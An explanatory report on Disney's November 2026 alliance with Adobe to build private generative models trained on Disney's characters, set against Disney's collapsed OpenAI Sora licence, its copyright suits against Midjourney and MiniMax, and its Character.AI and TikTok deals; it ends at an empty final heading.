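# Disney's alliance with Adobe to build AI models on its characters

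## What Disney and Adobe announced in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, the software company Adobe and The Walt Disney Company announced a multi-year alliance. Adobe's engineers will work with Disney on private generative models, which are AI systems trained on many examples to produce new pictures, video or sound. These models specialise in Disney's own characters, settings and visual styles. Disney's staff use them, starting with theme park design, but the public cannot. The companies plan further work in film and sports.

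The companies timed the announcement for Adobe MAX, Adobe's conference in Miami Beach for designers, photographers and video makers. They released it the day before the main programme, scheduled for 10 to 12 November after two days of preconference courses. On 10 November, Adobe (2026) announced its general product updates, including an assistant that operates its editing tools from plain-language instructions. Those products are for Adobe's customers in general and are separate from the Disney models.

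Most public information about the alliance comes from the companies' joint release and a post written the same day by Hannah Elsakr, the Adobe vice president who runs its new generative AI businesses. *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (Manfredi, 2026) stays close to the wording of the release. *Disney Partners With Adobe On AI Tools* (Lang, 2026) adds some history by discussing the deal alongside Disney's other recent AI ventures.

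### The companies and the parts of Disney involved

Adobe sells software for creative work, above all Photoshop for editing images and Premiere for editing video. Firefly is both its family of generative models and the app people use to run them. Adobe launched Firefly in 2023 as an image generator and later extended it to video, audio, vector graphics and 3D scenes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Adobe’s AI Foundry service lets companies create branded versions of its Firefly* (2025). The Disney alliance concerns Firefly Foundry, a service in which Adobe's engineers build a private model on one client's intellectual property (IP), meaning the characters, stories, designs and marks that the client owns through copyright and trademark.

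Disney has a lot to protect because it often makes money from the same character in more than one of its three business segments (Entertainment, Sports and Experiences). Elsa began in the film *Frozen* and now appears in parks, on ships and on merchandise, so a badly drawn Elsa is a problem for several departments.

Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs the company's theme parks, hotels and cruise ships, is the Disney unit furthest along in its work with Adobe. Walt Disney founded it in 1952. Its staff, called Imagineers, include architects, artists, scientists, model makers and show producers. Adobe describes their work as a long series of revisions, from a hand drawing through polished concept art and 3D renderings to the computer models that builders work from. The process can take years.

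The alliance also includes StudioLAB, which tries out new technology for The Walt Disney Studios, the company's film side, and ESPN Edge, which does the same for the sports network ESPN. In her post for Adobe (2026), Elsakr wrote that the first StudioLAB projects would be in post-production and visual effects. At ESPN the two companies will look for uses in highlights, documentaries and the network's archive.

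In their joint release, Adobe (2026) and Disney list Walt Disney World Resort, Disneyland Resort and Disney Cruise Line mainly as places and brands with which Adobe may promote its technology. They also promise support for "parks and cruise development pipelines", which means the design work that comes before anything opens. They do not announce software that guests will encounter on a visit, though a reader could infer this from *Disney and Adobe announce multi-year AI innovation partnership*, in which Mitchell (2026) describes technology for use across the theme parks and cruise line.

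### Generative models, training and base models

A generative image model is a program that turns a written instruction (a prompt), a sketch, or both into an image. It has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set through training. Programmers don't write rules for how it should draw a castle, for example.

In diffusion, the method behind many image generators, training starts with a picture and its caption. The training software adds random noise to the picture and has the model estimate the noise. It then compares the estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over many millions of captioned pictures. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step, with the prompt guiding each step, until a new picture is left.

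Training produces a set of parameter values, not a collection of pictures that the model can look things up in. This hardly matters for most subjects. For example, the training pictures show thousands of castles from every side, and almost any plausible castle will satisfy someone who asks for one.

Drawing a company's character leaves less room for error. Artists keep Mickey Mouse's ears round whichever way he turns his head, although solid ears would change shape with the angle. His gloves have three fingers and a thumb. A picture with foreshortened ears or an extra finger may satisfy a prompt for a cartoon mouse in red shorts, but Disney could not use it. Training on pictures in general pulls a model towards common features, while much of what makes a character recognisable is deliberately unusual.

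The choice of training pictures adds to the difficulty. Pictures collected from the open web mix official art with fan drawings, knockoffs and designs from several decades, often under the same name. A model trained only on licensed pictures, as SiliconANGLE reported of Firefly, may have so little Disney material in its training data that it has almost no basis for producing Stitch. Many current generators also accept reference pictures alongside the prompt, which helps, but the designer has to supply the right ones each time.

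Announcing its work with Imagineering in June 2026, Adobe (2026) wrote that models trained on scraped internet data "offer no guarantees around IP fidelity". Adobe sells an alternative to such models, and its announcement gave no error rates for either kind. A model that comes without a guarantee can still get a character right much of the time. Disney has sued the AI companies Midjourney and MiniMax for alleged copyright infringement, as Axios' *Disney puts Adobe's AI to work in its parks* (2026) reports, and it would have little reason to if general models could not produce recognisable versions of its characters. A recognisable version is good enough for a fan, but a design that sculptors and ride engineers will build from has to match the approved character every time, a property known as character fidelity.

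Liz Miller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that companies must adjust whatever they make with AI to their own fonts, colours and imagery, and that many have several brands that each look different. Disney is an extreme case of this problem. *Cars* has hard, glossy surfaces and *Lilo & Stitch* has soft watercolour backgrounds, and a designer who wants one style does not want a blend of the two.

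One remedy would be to train a new model on Disney's pictures alone. But even Disney's archive is small compared with the collections that general models require, and it was never meant to cover everything a picture may need, such as wet pavement, crowds or evening light on brick. So developers usually start with a general model that can already produce these things, called the base model, and train it further on the special material.

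Elsakr told VentureBeat that with Foundry, Adobe retrains its image or video model on a client's material more extensively than is customary, while the client keeps the benefit of "all the world's knowledge" in that model. Adobe calls this deep tuning. The Walt Disney Company similarly says that its own model starts from a base built on licensed and proprietary assets, which is then customised with over 70 years of Imagineering's work, from concept art to technical designs.

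### From early customer to alliance

Adobe launched Foundry on 20 October 2025 as AI Foundry, and VentureBeat named two early customers, the home improvement chain Home Depot and Walt Disney Imagineering. Eight days later, at that year's MAX in Los Angeles, Adobe (2025) presented the service again as Firefly Foundry. Elsakr said there that Adobe "has been working with" Imagineering, so some joint work must have come before the launch. Kyle Laughlin, who leads research and development at Imagineering, later said in The Walt Disney Company's account that Adobe had approached Imagineering and offered to make it one of the first clients. He said Imagineering accepted because it wanted to speed up its design process.

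At that stage Adobe was pitching Foundry largely to marketing departments. Its October release focused on brand campaigns and cited an Adobe study in which marketers expected demand for content to grow more than fivefold in two years. By January 2026 Adobe was pitching it more directly to the entertainment industry, with an endorsement from Bryan Lourd, the head of the talent agency Creative Artists Agency (Adobe, 2026).

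On 16 June 2026, Adobe announced its collaboration with Disney on park design, giving the first detailed public account of the work. Adobe listed a model that turns sketches into finished concept art, another that generates images of characters from franchises such as *Frozen* and *Moana*, and a tool that makes 3D prototypes from flat designs. The announcement mostly described future work, saying that Imagineers "will soon" use the models. Laughlin told Axios at the time that other Disney teams were watching closely and already considering similar uses.

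The November alliance made that interest official. It brought in StudioLAB and ESPN Edge, and it gave Adobe the title "Official AI Innovation Partner" and a place in Disney's marketing. Its effect on the Imagineers is less clear. According to the joint release from Adobe and Disney, Imagineering's research and development group is "already using" Foundry. In a post for Adobe the same day, Elsakr wrote that the Imagineers are "experimenting" with it. Both can be true, since research groups do a lot of experimenting, but "experimenting" seems the safer description of their progress. Neither text mentions a ride, hotel or ship that Imagineers have designed with the models.

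The film and sports work looks to be at an even earlier stage. The companies said in the release that joint projects with StudioLAB and ESPN Edge were under way, but described nearly all of the content as things the partners "will" explore or identify. No finished film tool, additional Disney unit or other development appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Who can use the models

Disney and Adobe describe the models as proprietary and intended to support Disney's creative teams. The deal does not give Disney+ subscribers or paying Photoshop and Firefly users a tool for generating Mickey Mouse. Adobe said at the 2025 launch of its Foundry service that it includes an application for clients to test their models and decide who in their organisation may use them.

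Elsakr told VentureBeat in October 2025 that Adobe keeps a client's IP separate from the ordinary Firefly: "We never take that back into the base model". She was describing Foundry clients in general, a year before the alliance, and the assurance is Adobe's own. Disney would still have strong reasons to insist on it, because using its pictures to improve the ordinary Firefly could let other Adobe customers generate characters such as Stitch, which would undercut the point of having a private model.

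Disney has been willing elsewhere to let the public generate pictures of its characters. Its earlier agreement with OpenAI would have let consumers put them in videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but OpenAI shut Sora down. Lang also notes that in late 2025 Disney announced generative AI tools for Disney+ users as part of an overhaul of the streaming service. Those plans are separate from the work with Adobe, which does not include a character generator for subscribers.

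The models are private, but the public may see their outputs. Adobe and Disney promise "production-ready outputs", and the October 2025 release advertised Foundry's results as ready for external use. Visitors to a Disney park may eventually walk through a place that began as a sketch and a generated picture, even though they have no access to the model that produced the picture.

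## What each company gives and gets

Adobe provides software and specialists. Disney provides material to train the models on, a famous name for Adobe's customer list and opportunities for publicity. The two companies did not mention a price in their release. Disney may well pay Adobe for some things, as customers normally pay software suppliers, but the arrangement also looks a lot like the sponsorships that other companies pay Disney for.

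### What Adobe provides

In their joint release, Adobe and Disney list four products: Firefly, Firefly Foundry, Premiere and Photoshop. Disney's staff probably know the last two already, since Elsakr says there that Adobe's tools have supported Disney's production, marketing and digital services for decades.

The newer parts are Foundry, "early access" to Adobe's latest technology, and "dedicated engineering and research resources". Early access usually means trying features before their general release. Disney would get a head start and perhaps some influence over the features, while Adobe would learn from demanding users what doesn't work yet. The companies don't say how early the access is, or whether other large customers get the same. In her post for Adobe, Elsakr writes only "access", without the word "early".

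Adobe's specialists may be worth more to Disney than the software. When Adobe presented Foundry in October 2025, it said that clients would work with its applied AI scientists and "forward-deployed engineers", who work alongside a client's own staff. These specialists train the model, help the client decide what to use it for and advise on changes to the client's working methods. Adobe also supplies the computing infrastructure for training. That month, it brought the team from Invoke, which made generative software for creative production, into the Foundry group. Adobe and Disney did not say in November how many of these people will work on Disney's models.

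### What Disney provides

Adobe needs Disney's pictures and designs to build the models. It has promised to keep clients' material out of the standard version of Firefly, but it can presumably reuse what its engineers learn from the job, such as how to prepare decades of hand drawings for training. That experience would help it build models for other film studios or toy makers.

The release covers the publicity before the technology. It says the alliance "enables Adobe to amplify their innovation stories" with Disney's American resorts, its cruise line, StudioLAB and ESPN Edge. This includes marketing campaigns, industry events and "customer storytelling". The next sentence, which starts with "In addition", is about AI for Disney's creative teams. Elsakr's post follows the same order.

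Adobe might film a case study about an Imagineer or put a Disney executive on stage at one of its conferences. The companies expect the relationship to feature at two of them, Adobe MAX and Adobe Summit. Software companies value such appearances because a prospective customer is more likely to believe another customer than a salesperson.

Adobe will also "increase its presence across Disney's media platforms" to reach entertainment and sports audiences. This most likely means advertising or sponsored programming on outlets such as ESPN. The release doesn't specify the form or whether Adobe will buy any advertising separately.

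### An official partner among others

The release calls Adobe "an Official AI Innovation Partner of The Walt Disney Company". Mitchell and Stout (2026), in separate pieces, the latter titled *Adobe Disney AI alliance and Google partnership*, both described Adobe as Disney's "official AI innovation partner". Their wording makes it sound as though Disney has only one. The release doesn't describe the deal as exclusive, and "an" leaves Disney free to give another AI company the same title.

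This doesn't mean Disney has already done so. Other Disney sponsorship titles also use the indefinite article. On its *Disney Sponsorships* page, the car rental company Enterprise calls itself "An Official Transportation Provider of runDisney", Disney's series of running events. The "an" in Adobe's title may just be standard legal wording.

Other technology companies have held roles like Adobe's at StudioLAB and ESPN Edge. In 2020, Disney listed StudioLAB's "Innovation Partners" as Accenture, Cisco, HPE, Microsoft and Verizon, and Adobe now has the same title there. ESPN Edge started with Accenture, Microsoft and Verizon, according to TV Technology's *ESPN Launches ESPN Edge Innovation Center*. The partner panel at its 2025 conference included Accenture, Microsoft, Meta and the sports video company WSC Sports, according to Laughing Place's *ESPN Edge Through the Eyes of a Disney Innovation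 Enthusiast*. Microsoft and Meta both develop generative AI, so Adobe is not the only ESPN Edge partner working in that field.

The deal could still be exclusive in a narrower sense. Sponsors often buy exclusivity for one category of product, which is why a stadium tends to sell only one brand of cola. ESPN launched Edge with partnerships in four categories: technology, consulting, connectivity and hardware. Disney may have promised Adobe, for example, not to give a similar title to a rival maker of design software, but neither company has announced this.

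### How far the deal is a sponsorship

The only Disney executive quoted in the joint release is Becca Vodnoy, senior vice president of Corporate Alliances. Tiffany Rende, who previously held that post, was responsible for "marketing and branding alliances" with other companies, according to blooloop's *Tiffany Rende Appointed Senior Vice President, Corporate Alliances*.

In the job advertisement *Senior Manager, Alliance Management* (2026), Disney says that its Corporate Alliances department creates "marketing and sponsorship programs" and manages relationships between partners and Disney's business units. The successful applicant would negotiate renewals, track the return on investment and persuade other parts of Disney to help meet the partners' business objectives. Disney asks for seven years' experience in fields such as marketing, promotions and sponsorship, but does not ask for experience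 in buying software.

In another advertisement, *Partnership Marketing Manager*, Disney writes that one team in the department helps "secure and protect key renewals and fees from Alliance Partners", so the department's partners usually pay Disney. Partners seem to fund work at Imagineering too, since an advertisement for a job there, reposted by the recruitment site Simplify as *Manager Partnership Planning*, mentions "alliance-funded projects in the parks". None of these documents concerns Adobe, and Disney could have made an exception for a company whose technology it wanted.

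The closest available comparison is with the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a founding partner of StudioLAB. *Disney Studio Lab Partnership Overview*, an undated information sheet for HPE staff, lists the company's benefits. HPE could call itself the "Official Server of StudioLAB at Walt Disney Studios" in the United States, and it received case studies, testimonials, quotes and speaking opportunities. It could also bring customers to the lab once it reopened. The sheet comes from a personal portfolio site, so it is weaker evidence than a contract or an official announcement, but the benefits it lists resemble those that Adobe and Disney describe.

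HPE contributed technology too, applying AI and high-performance computing to filmmaking at StudioLAB, according to the sheet. Cisco's agreement with the lab was similarly mixed. Its technology chief looked forward to the chance to "prototype, develop and showcase new technology" there (Cisco, 2018). Suppliers can use a Disney lab to develop products, and it is also a very good place to show them to potential customers.

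Disney also appears to want more from Adobe than a fee. Imagineering was already working with Foundry a year before the alliance, so the technical project doesn't depend on the marketing package. Kevin Lopes, who runs innovation at ESPN, has distinguished ESPN Edge partnerships from ordinary commercial deals. According to Barrett Media, he said at a 2023 conference that business development goes where the money is, but that ESPN can be "uber-selective" about its innovation partners. However, he was speaking at an event that promoted those partnerships.

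Disney and Adobe have most likely added a sponsorship to a technology project that was already under way. Sponsors often pay part of their fee in goods or services, so Adobe could be supplying engineers and software partly in return for the title and the publicity. It could equally be charging Disney the full price for Foundry and paying separately for advertising.

Praise from Disney's executives may be part of what Adobe gets from the alliance. Adobe's deal provides for "customer storytelling", and testimonials were among the benefits that HPE received from its partnership. In Elsakr's post, Laughlin says that Adobe's tools help Imagineers "explore bigger ideas" and work faster. He has seen the tools in use and may well mean it, but his statement should carry less weight than an independent test would.

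### How Adobe charges for Foundry

The research firm Forrester wrote in *Adobe’s Firefly Foundry Reveals A Creative Technology Split Screen* (2025) that Foundry's price depends on the project's scope, the number of experts and the timeline. TechCrunch instead described the pricing as usage-based.

The two descriptions could apply to different stages. Building a model takes specialists' time, so it makes sense to price that stage like a consulting project. Once the model is running, every picture or video clip uses computing power, which Adobe could charge for by volume. Neither description shows that Disney pays this way, and a customer of its size would normally negotiate its own terms.

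How Disney pays for a model affects how its staff use it. Imagineers might want two hundred versions of a hotel lobby before they settle on one. If Disney has paid a fixed price for the project, extra versions don't add to the cost. If it pays by usage, each version adds to the bill, so the department has a reason to keep track of how many it makes.

Adobe has a cheaper product, Firefly Custom Models, for companies with simpler needs. A client uploads its own material, and Adobe's software fine-tunes a Firefly model on it, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Because clients do this themselves, Adobe can add customers without assigning a team of scientists to each one. The product would probably suit a bakery chain that wants all its packaging in the same style.

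Foundry is a managed service, and Adobe has to do much of the work from scratch for each client. Its experts help the client choose and prepare suitable material and train the model. The more extensive retraining also takes more computing power, and Foundry can handle video, audio, vector graphics and 3D as well as still images. Only Disney may use a *Frozen* model, so Adobe can't spread the cost over thousands of subscribers. Disney therefore has to cover nearly all of it, unless Adobe accepts a lower price for the publicity.

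### What Adobe stands to gain

Adobe would benefit from the attention. Forrester observed that Adobe launched Foundry more quietly than its other announcements at MAX in 2025, while much of the industry was moving towards self-service. Amazon, Canva, Google and the advertising group WPP had all introduced tools that let businesses make their own marketing material. Foundry requires more time and closer involvement from clients, so Adobe needs to show that some clients find it worth the effort.

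Disney is an unusually good customer for Adobe to point to, because it has exacting standards for its characters and has taken AI companies to court over them. Other owners of valuable characters may reason that a supplier acceptable to Disney's lawyers will be acceptable to theirs. If they do, Adobe could get more business from them than from Disney.

The deal also helps Adobe compete with companies that make general-purpose AI. Creative Bloq's *Disney's AI deal with Adobe is raising eyebrows* (2026) noted that Adobe "isn't an OpenAI, Google or Anthropic" and suggested that this could be why the partnership suits both sides. Adobe has an advantage because many artists already work in its programs. It said in the October 2025 announcement that Foundry models would work in Creative Cloud, its collection of design software, and in the Firefly app. A Disney artist could then generate and correct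 a picture without leaving Adobe's products, which would make it harder for a rival to win Disney over with a slightly better image generator.

Adobe also depends on some of these competitors. Forrester noted in 2025 that Adobe's marketing and design products GenStudio and Express offered outside models, including Google's Gemini, Imagen and Veo. Stout reported that Adobe deepened its partnership with Google at the conference where it announced the Disney alliance. When customers can use Google's models through Adobe's software, Adobe needs something else to sell them, such as a private model built by its engineers.

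Disney's fame doesn't necessarily make it a lucrative customer for Adobe. Adobe's strategic interest in the alliance would be a reason to charge Disney less, or even to pay for the association, so it can't be used to estimate the contract's value.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Adobe and Disney left these terms out of their joint release:

- The price of the models, software and specialists, including any discount.
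- Who pays whom. Disney may be a customer, a recipient of sponsorship fees, or both.
- The length of the alliance, beyond "multi-year", and the conditions for ending or renewing it.
- Whether Adobe has exclusivity in any category, and whether Disney may commission similar models from other companies.
- What happens to the models when the term ends. Disney might keep using them, take them to another supplier or have Adobe delete them. The answer depends partly on who owns them, and partly on whether they can run outside Adobe's systems.

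A private model becomes more useful as staff build their routines around it. If Disney can't take the model elsewhere, it would be in a weak position at renewal and could have to pay more. Disney has probably thought of this, given its experience with licensing, but the terms aren't public.

Disney's latest results add little information about the alliance. *Disney+ and Hulu's Combined Q4 Profit Climbs to $824 Million* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $25.9 billion in its fourth fiscal quarter. In its summary of the earnings call on 17 November, eight days after the Adobe announcement, Disney (2026) listed an agreement with TikTok and the hiring of its first chief technology officer, Karandeep Anand, among the year's key decisions, but not the alliance with Adobe.

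Anand is trying to establish a unified approach to AI across Disney's business units and has met some friction, according to *Josh D’Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming* (Cheng, 2026). A common approach could bring Adobe's tools to more departments, or lead Disney to choose other suppliers for those departments.

Disney also expects cost cuts to save it $3 billion a year by fiscal 2029, Manfredi reported. That target is for the whole company, not a forecast of savings from Adobe's models. Chief executive Josh D'Amaro said on the August earnings call that AI "isn't simply about efficiency", according to Disney (2026).

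US securities rules require listed companies to disclose material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business. For a company of Disney's size, a software and sponsorship deal could be very large and still not qualify. Adobe is smaller and has more reason to talk about the alliance. Its fiscal year ends around the end of November and it usually reports in mid-December, so its first results since the announcement are probably days away.

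## Disney's earlier AI deals and its lawsuits against AI companies

Disney has responded to generative AI by licensing its characters to a public service, suing services for using them without permission, and having a private model built for its own staff. When it agreed in December 2025 to put its characters into OpenAI's Sora, it was already suing the image generator Midjourney, and Imagineering was already working with Adobe.

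A private model helps Disney's Imagineers, but it doesn't stop other people from generating Stitch on another company's service. A lawsuit might stop them, but it doesn't give Disney's designers a tool. A public licence lets fans generate Stitch legally, but Disney then has to accept what they make.

### The agreement with OpenAI

Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year licensing agreement on 11 December 2025 (Disney, 2025). OpenAI's Sora app let people make short videos from written prompts and share them. The agreement would let them use more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars, along with costumes, props, vehicles and well-known places. ChatGPT's image generator would draw on the same characters. The companies expected both services to start generating content with the characters in early 2026.

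The licence did not cover performers' faces or voices. In its release, Disney described the characters as "animated, masked and creature characters". Darth Vader and Yoda fit that description, while Luke Skywalker would appear only in an animated or illustrated version. Woody from *Toy Story* could not have spoken with Tom Hanks's voice. Performers often hold rights of their own, so Disney may not have been free to license their faces and voices.

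Disney planned to stream a selection of the fans' videos on Disney+. It also planned to use OpenAI's models to build new products for subscribers and to give its employees ChatGPT. OpenAI promised age-appropriate policies and controls against illegal or harmful content. The companies did not mention Disney approving videos before fans shared them, and checking every clip would hardly have been practical.

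Disney would have paid cash to OpenAI, even though OpenAI was the one licensing Disney's characters. Disney agreed to buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares and would also have been a major customer. It would also have received warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) described the deal as one made entirely in warrants, without a cash licensing fee. Disney's reward would therefore have depended largely on how much OpenAI's shares rose.

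Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, called the OpenAI deal an opportunity and said, "We'd rather participate than be disrupted by it". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Bob Iger says Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an 'opportunity'*, also reported that OpenAI would have exclusivity for part of the three-year deal. Other AI companies would have had to wait for a similar licence.

### How the agreement collapsed

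On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, including its app, website and developer version. The service needed a lot of computing power when the leading AI companies were short of it, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explained. Sora was also losing popularity. Its app, released in September 2025, had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen by 45%.

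OpenAI said it was moving staff and resources to work such as business tools, coding products and robotics. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* added explanations from industry observers, who pointed to the cost of generating video, the difficulty of making money from it and unresolved copyright problems. These explanations are compatible, since an expensive product with a shrinking audience is an obvious one to cut when computing power is scarce. Famous characters might have brought some users back, but that would have used more computing power.

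An unnamed source told Axios that the closure ended the Disney deal before any money changed hands. This is consistent with the announcement, which said the two companies still had to negotiate definitive agreements and get approval from their boards. The law firm Hughes Hubbard wrote in *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* that the companies never finalised the deal and that the news reportedly blindsided Disney. Disney therefore never made the planned $1 billion investment.

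Disney responded politely, telling Axios that it would keep working with AI platforms to "find new ways to meet fans where they are" while respecting IP and creators' rights. It had lost little money, but it no longer had a service where fans could generate its characters with permission.

The collapse exposed a weakness of licensing characters for another company's product. Disney could choose which characters went into Sora, but it could not make OpenAI keep Sora open. Disney faces a similar risk with Adobe, which could lose interest in Foundry. But Adobe charges Foundry's clients directly, so it can keep the service going without millions of users.

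### The lawsuit against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 in a federal court in California. Warner Bros. sued the company a few months later, and the court combined the cases. The studios allege that Midjourney copied their works to train its models and that the models produce pictures of their characters on request. The complaint puts Midjourney's pictures next to official images of the same characters. In *Midjourney*, an article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Сизов (2026) mentions Bart Simpson and Darth Vader among the examples.

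Midjourney argues in its defence that fair use covers training on pictures of copyrighted characters. Fair use is the part of US copyright law that allows some uses of protected works without permission.

Pictures from the model are good evidence of what it can produce, but weaker evidence of exactly what Midjourney trained it on. The studios will soon know more about the training data. On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved a procedure for handing it over, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control. The copy must include captions and other data attached to the files. A named person must declare under penalty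 of perjury that Midjourney left nothing out, and the studios' lawyers may question that person.

The lawyers can then search the data directly for Disney's films. If they find many frames from *Frozen*, Midjourney will struggle to deny having copied them. It could still argue that the copying was fair use, so the data alone won't decide the case.

In July 2026 Midjourney also asked the court to rule in its favour on one of the claims, contributory infringement, which means responsibility for helping somebody else to infringe. It relied on a Supreme Court decision from March, in a case involving Cox, that limited this responsibility for internet providers. The studios replied in August that Midjourney had misread the decision and that they could still sue a company for intentionally promoting infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported. In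 mid-October the motion was still pending and the sides were still exchanging evidence. If Midjourney wins the motion, the studios can continue with their claims about Midjourney's own copying.

In a dispute that bears on projects like the one with Adobe, Midjourney wants the studios to reveal how they use AI themselves. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered them to produce some of this information but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The order covers generative AI only where it leads to pictures and videos for consumers. The following month Midjourney asked the court to remove that limit, arguing that if the studios train models for internal work such as storyboards, this could also show that the industry customarily trains AI on unlicensed material.

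David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer, had called an earlier version of the request a fishing expedition, but documents about Disney's internal models could matter to Midjourney. A model that Disney trains only on its own characters would not help Midjourney's argument much, because Disney doesn't need permission to copy pictures it owns. The base model underneath would be more relevant, since it learned from other people's pictures. Adobe's account of where those pictures came from is therefore important to Disney too.

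Singer has also said that the studios want Midjourney to stop copying their films and shows, but do not want to stop AI technology or close the company's business. Disney could benefit from a win even if Midjourney stayed open, because other developers would have a stronger reason to pay for licences. If Midjourney wins on fair use, those developers may see little reason to pay for something they can take legally.

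### MiniMax, Google and ByteDance

In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, a Chinese company whose Hailuo service generates videos. They similarly complained that users could generate videos of the studios' characters, though MiniMax had no licence to use them. MiniMax had advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Because MiniMax is based in China, the studios may find it hard to collect damages or enforce an order even if they win in California.

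Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that can precede a lawsuit. The letter accused Google's AI services of infringing Disney's copyrights. When Axios listed Disney's legal actions over AI in June 2026, it still listed Google as the recipient of a letter, not a defendant.

Disney sent that letter the day before it announced the OpenAI agreement. The timing makes commercial sense because OpenAI was about to receive a licence that was exclusive for a time, and the exclusivity would have been worth less if people could get the same characters from Google for free. Adobe's position is a little awkward because some of its products offer models from Google, which Disney has accused of infringement.

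Disney has also accused ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, of training AI on Disney's works. *Malgré son conflit avec Character.AI, Disney recrute Karandeep Anand* (2026), published by the French site Begeek, links to the site's earlier report on that dispute.

### From a warning letter to job offers

Disney also sent a letter to Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. Disney complained in September 2025 that the service was using its characters without permission. Character.AI removed them, so a lawsuit seems to have been unnecessary.

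A year later, on 18 September 2026, Disney named Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first company-wide chief technology officer. He started on 2 October and reports to Disney's chief executive, D'Amaro. His responsibilities include AI platforms, data management and engineering, according to The Straits Times' *Disney taps AI executive Karandeep Anand as first tech chief* (2026). Anand previously worked at Microsoft and Facebook.

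On the day Disney announced its new executive's appointment, it also signed an agreement with Character.AI on transition services (help during a handover). The agreement appears in a court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which Character.AI published after filing for bankruptcy on 12 October. Character.AI's chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

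Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's IP and for some of the company's legal claims. This was the "stalking horse" bid, the opening offer that rivals in a bankruptcy auction have to beat. No rival beat it, and on 2 December Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Disney had won the assets. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

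Disney is not buying the chatbot service. A separate bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered more than $32 million for it and plans to keep it running. As a company that sells family holidays, Disney has good reason not to want the service. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, without admitting liability, settled lawsuits from families who said that chatbots had harmed their children.

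The staff will cost Disney far more than the licence. Disney plans to spend about $180 million over three years to pay and retain 66 people, according to *After A Year Of Layoffs, Disney Finds $180 Million For Recruits* (Lang, 2026), which cites *Business Insider* and bankruptcy filings. That averages roughly $900,000 per person a year, though Disney may divide it very unevenly. Character.AI had about 86 employees at the end of September, so Disney is taking on most of its staff.

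These recruits don't obviously replace Adobe. Their experience is mainly with chatbots, which would be more useful for a talking character than for a drawing of a hotel lobby. But Disney will have more people who understand how to build and run AI models, which should help it judge what its suppliers offer. It may also make Disney more willing to build things itself when a supplier's contract ends.

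### Fan videos on TikTok

On 5 August 2026, Disney (2026) announced an agreement that will let TikTok creators make videos with material from its films and shows. Participating creators will have access to "assets" related to hundreds of titles. Their videos will appear on TikTok and in Verts, a feed of vertical videos in the Disney+ app. The companies planned to try the scheme in the United States before extending it to other countries. They also announced a programme that rewards selected creators with events, career opportunities and greater visibility.

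Creative Bloq called the TikTok deal the nearest replacement so far for the Sora deal. Under both, the public makes short videos with Disney's characters, and some end up on Disney+. *Disney signs deal to let TikTok users add film extracts* (2026), a report by the French news agency AFP in The Citizen, describes creators adding extracts from Disney films. An extract from *Moana* already contains a correctly drawn Moana, whereas in Sora a model would have had to draw her again for every video.

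Disney's announcement does not mention a licence fee or generative AI, leaving open whether creators may alter the extracts with AI tools. Disney may be after publicity and a steady supply of videos for its app. In support of this, TikTok said that nearly half of the viewers it surveyed had watched a film or show after discovering entertainment content on TikTok. The figure comes from TikTok's own data and depends on what people remembered doing, so Disney can't use it to work out how many extra viewers the deal will bring.

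### Public licences, lawsuits and private models compared

The TikTok agreement doesn't give anyone a generative model, so the table uses OpenAI as the example of a public licence.

| | Public licence (OpenAI) | Lawsuit (Midjourney) | Private model (Adobe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can generate the characters | Sora and ChatGPT users, had the deal gone ahead | Midjourney's subscribers, unless a ruling or settlement stops them | Disney's own staff |
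| Who controls the model | OpenAI, within the limits of the licence | Midjourney | Adobe builds it and Disney decides who may use it; the owner is undisclosed |
| What Disney gets | Warrants, fan videos for Disney+ and attention | Possibly damages, an order to stop or a paid licence | Faster design work, if the models perform well, and possibly sponsorship money |
| What can go wrong | Users make embarrassing videos, or the service closes | Disney loses and other companies copy freely | The results are poor, or Disney comes to depend on Adobe |

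Disney could probably gain the most from licences that let the public use its characters, because millions of people might pay to play with them. The Sora deal never got far enough to test this. Payment was in warrants, so the deal also doesn't show the cash price of a licence to use 200 characters.

Damages could also be large, because US law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work and Disney owns a great many works. But lawsuits are slow, and Disney can't plan a budget around winning one. Midjourney could in theory settle by agreeing to a licensing deal like OpenAI's.

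A private model has the least commercial appeal, since fans can't buy anything from it. But designers can discard any bad pictures it makes, such as Mickey with an extra finger or Elsa in a scene Disney would never allow. The worst problem with a public service is that fans can post such pictures before Disney notices, as they could have on Sora.

### Control or permission

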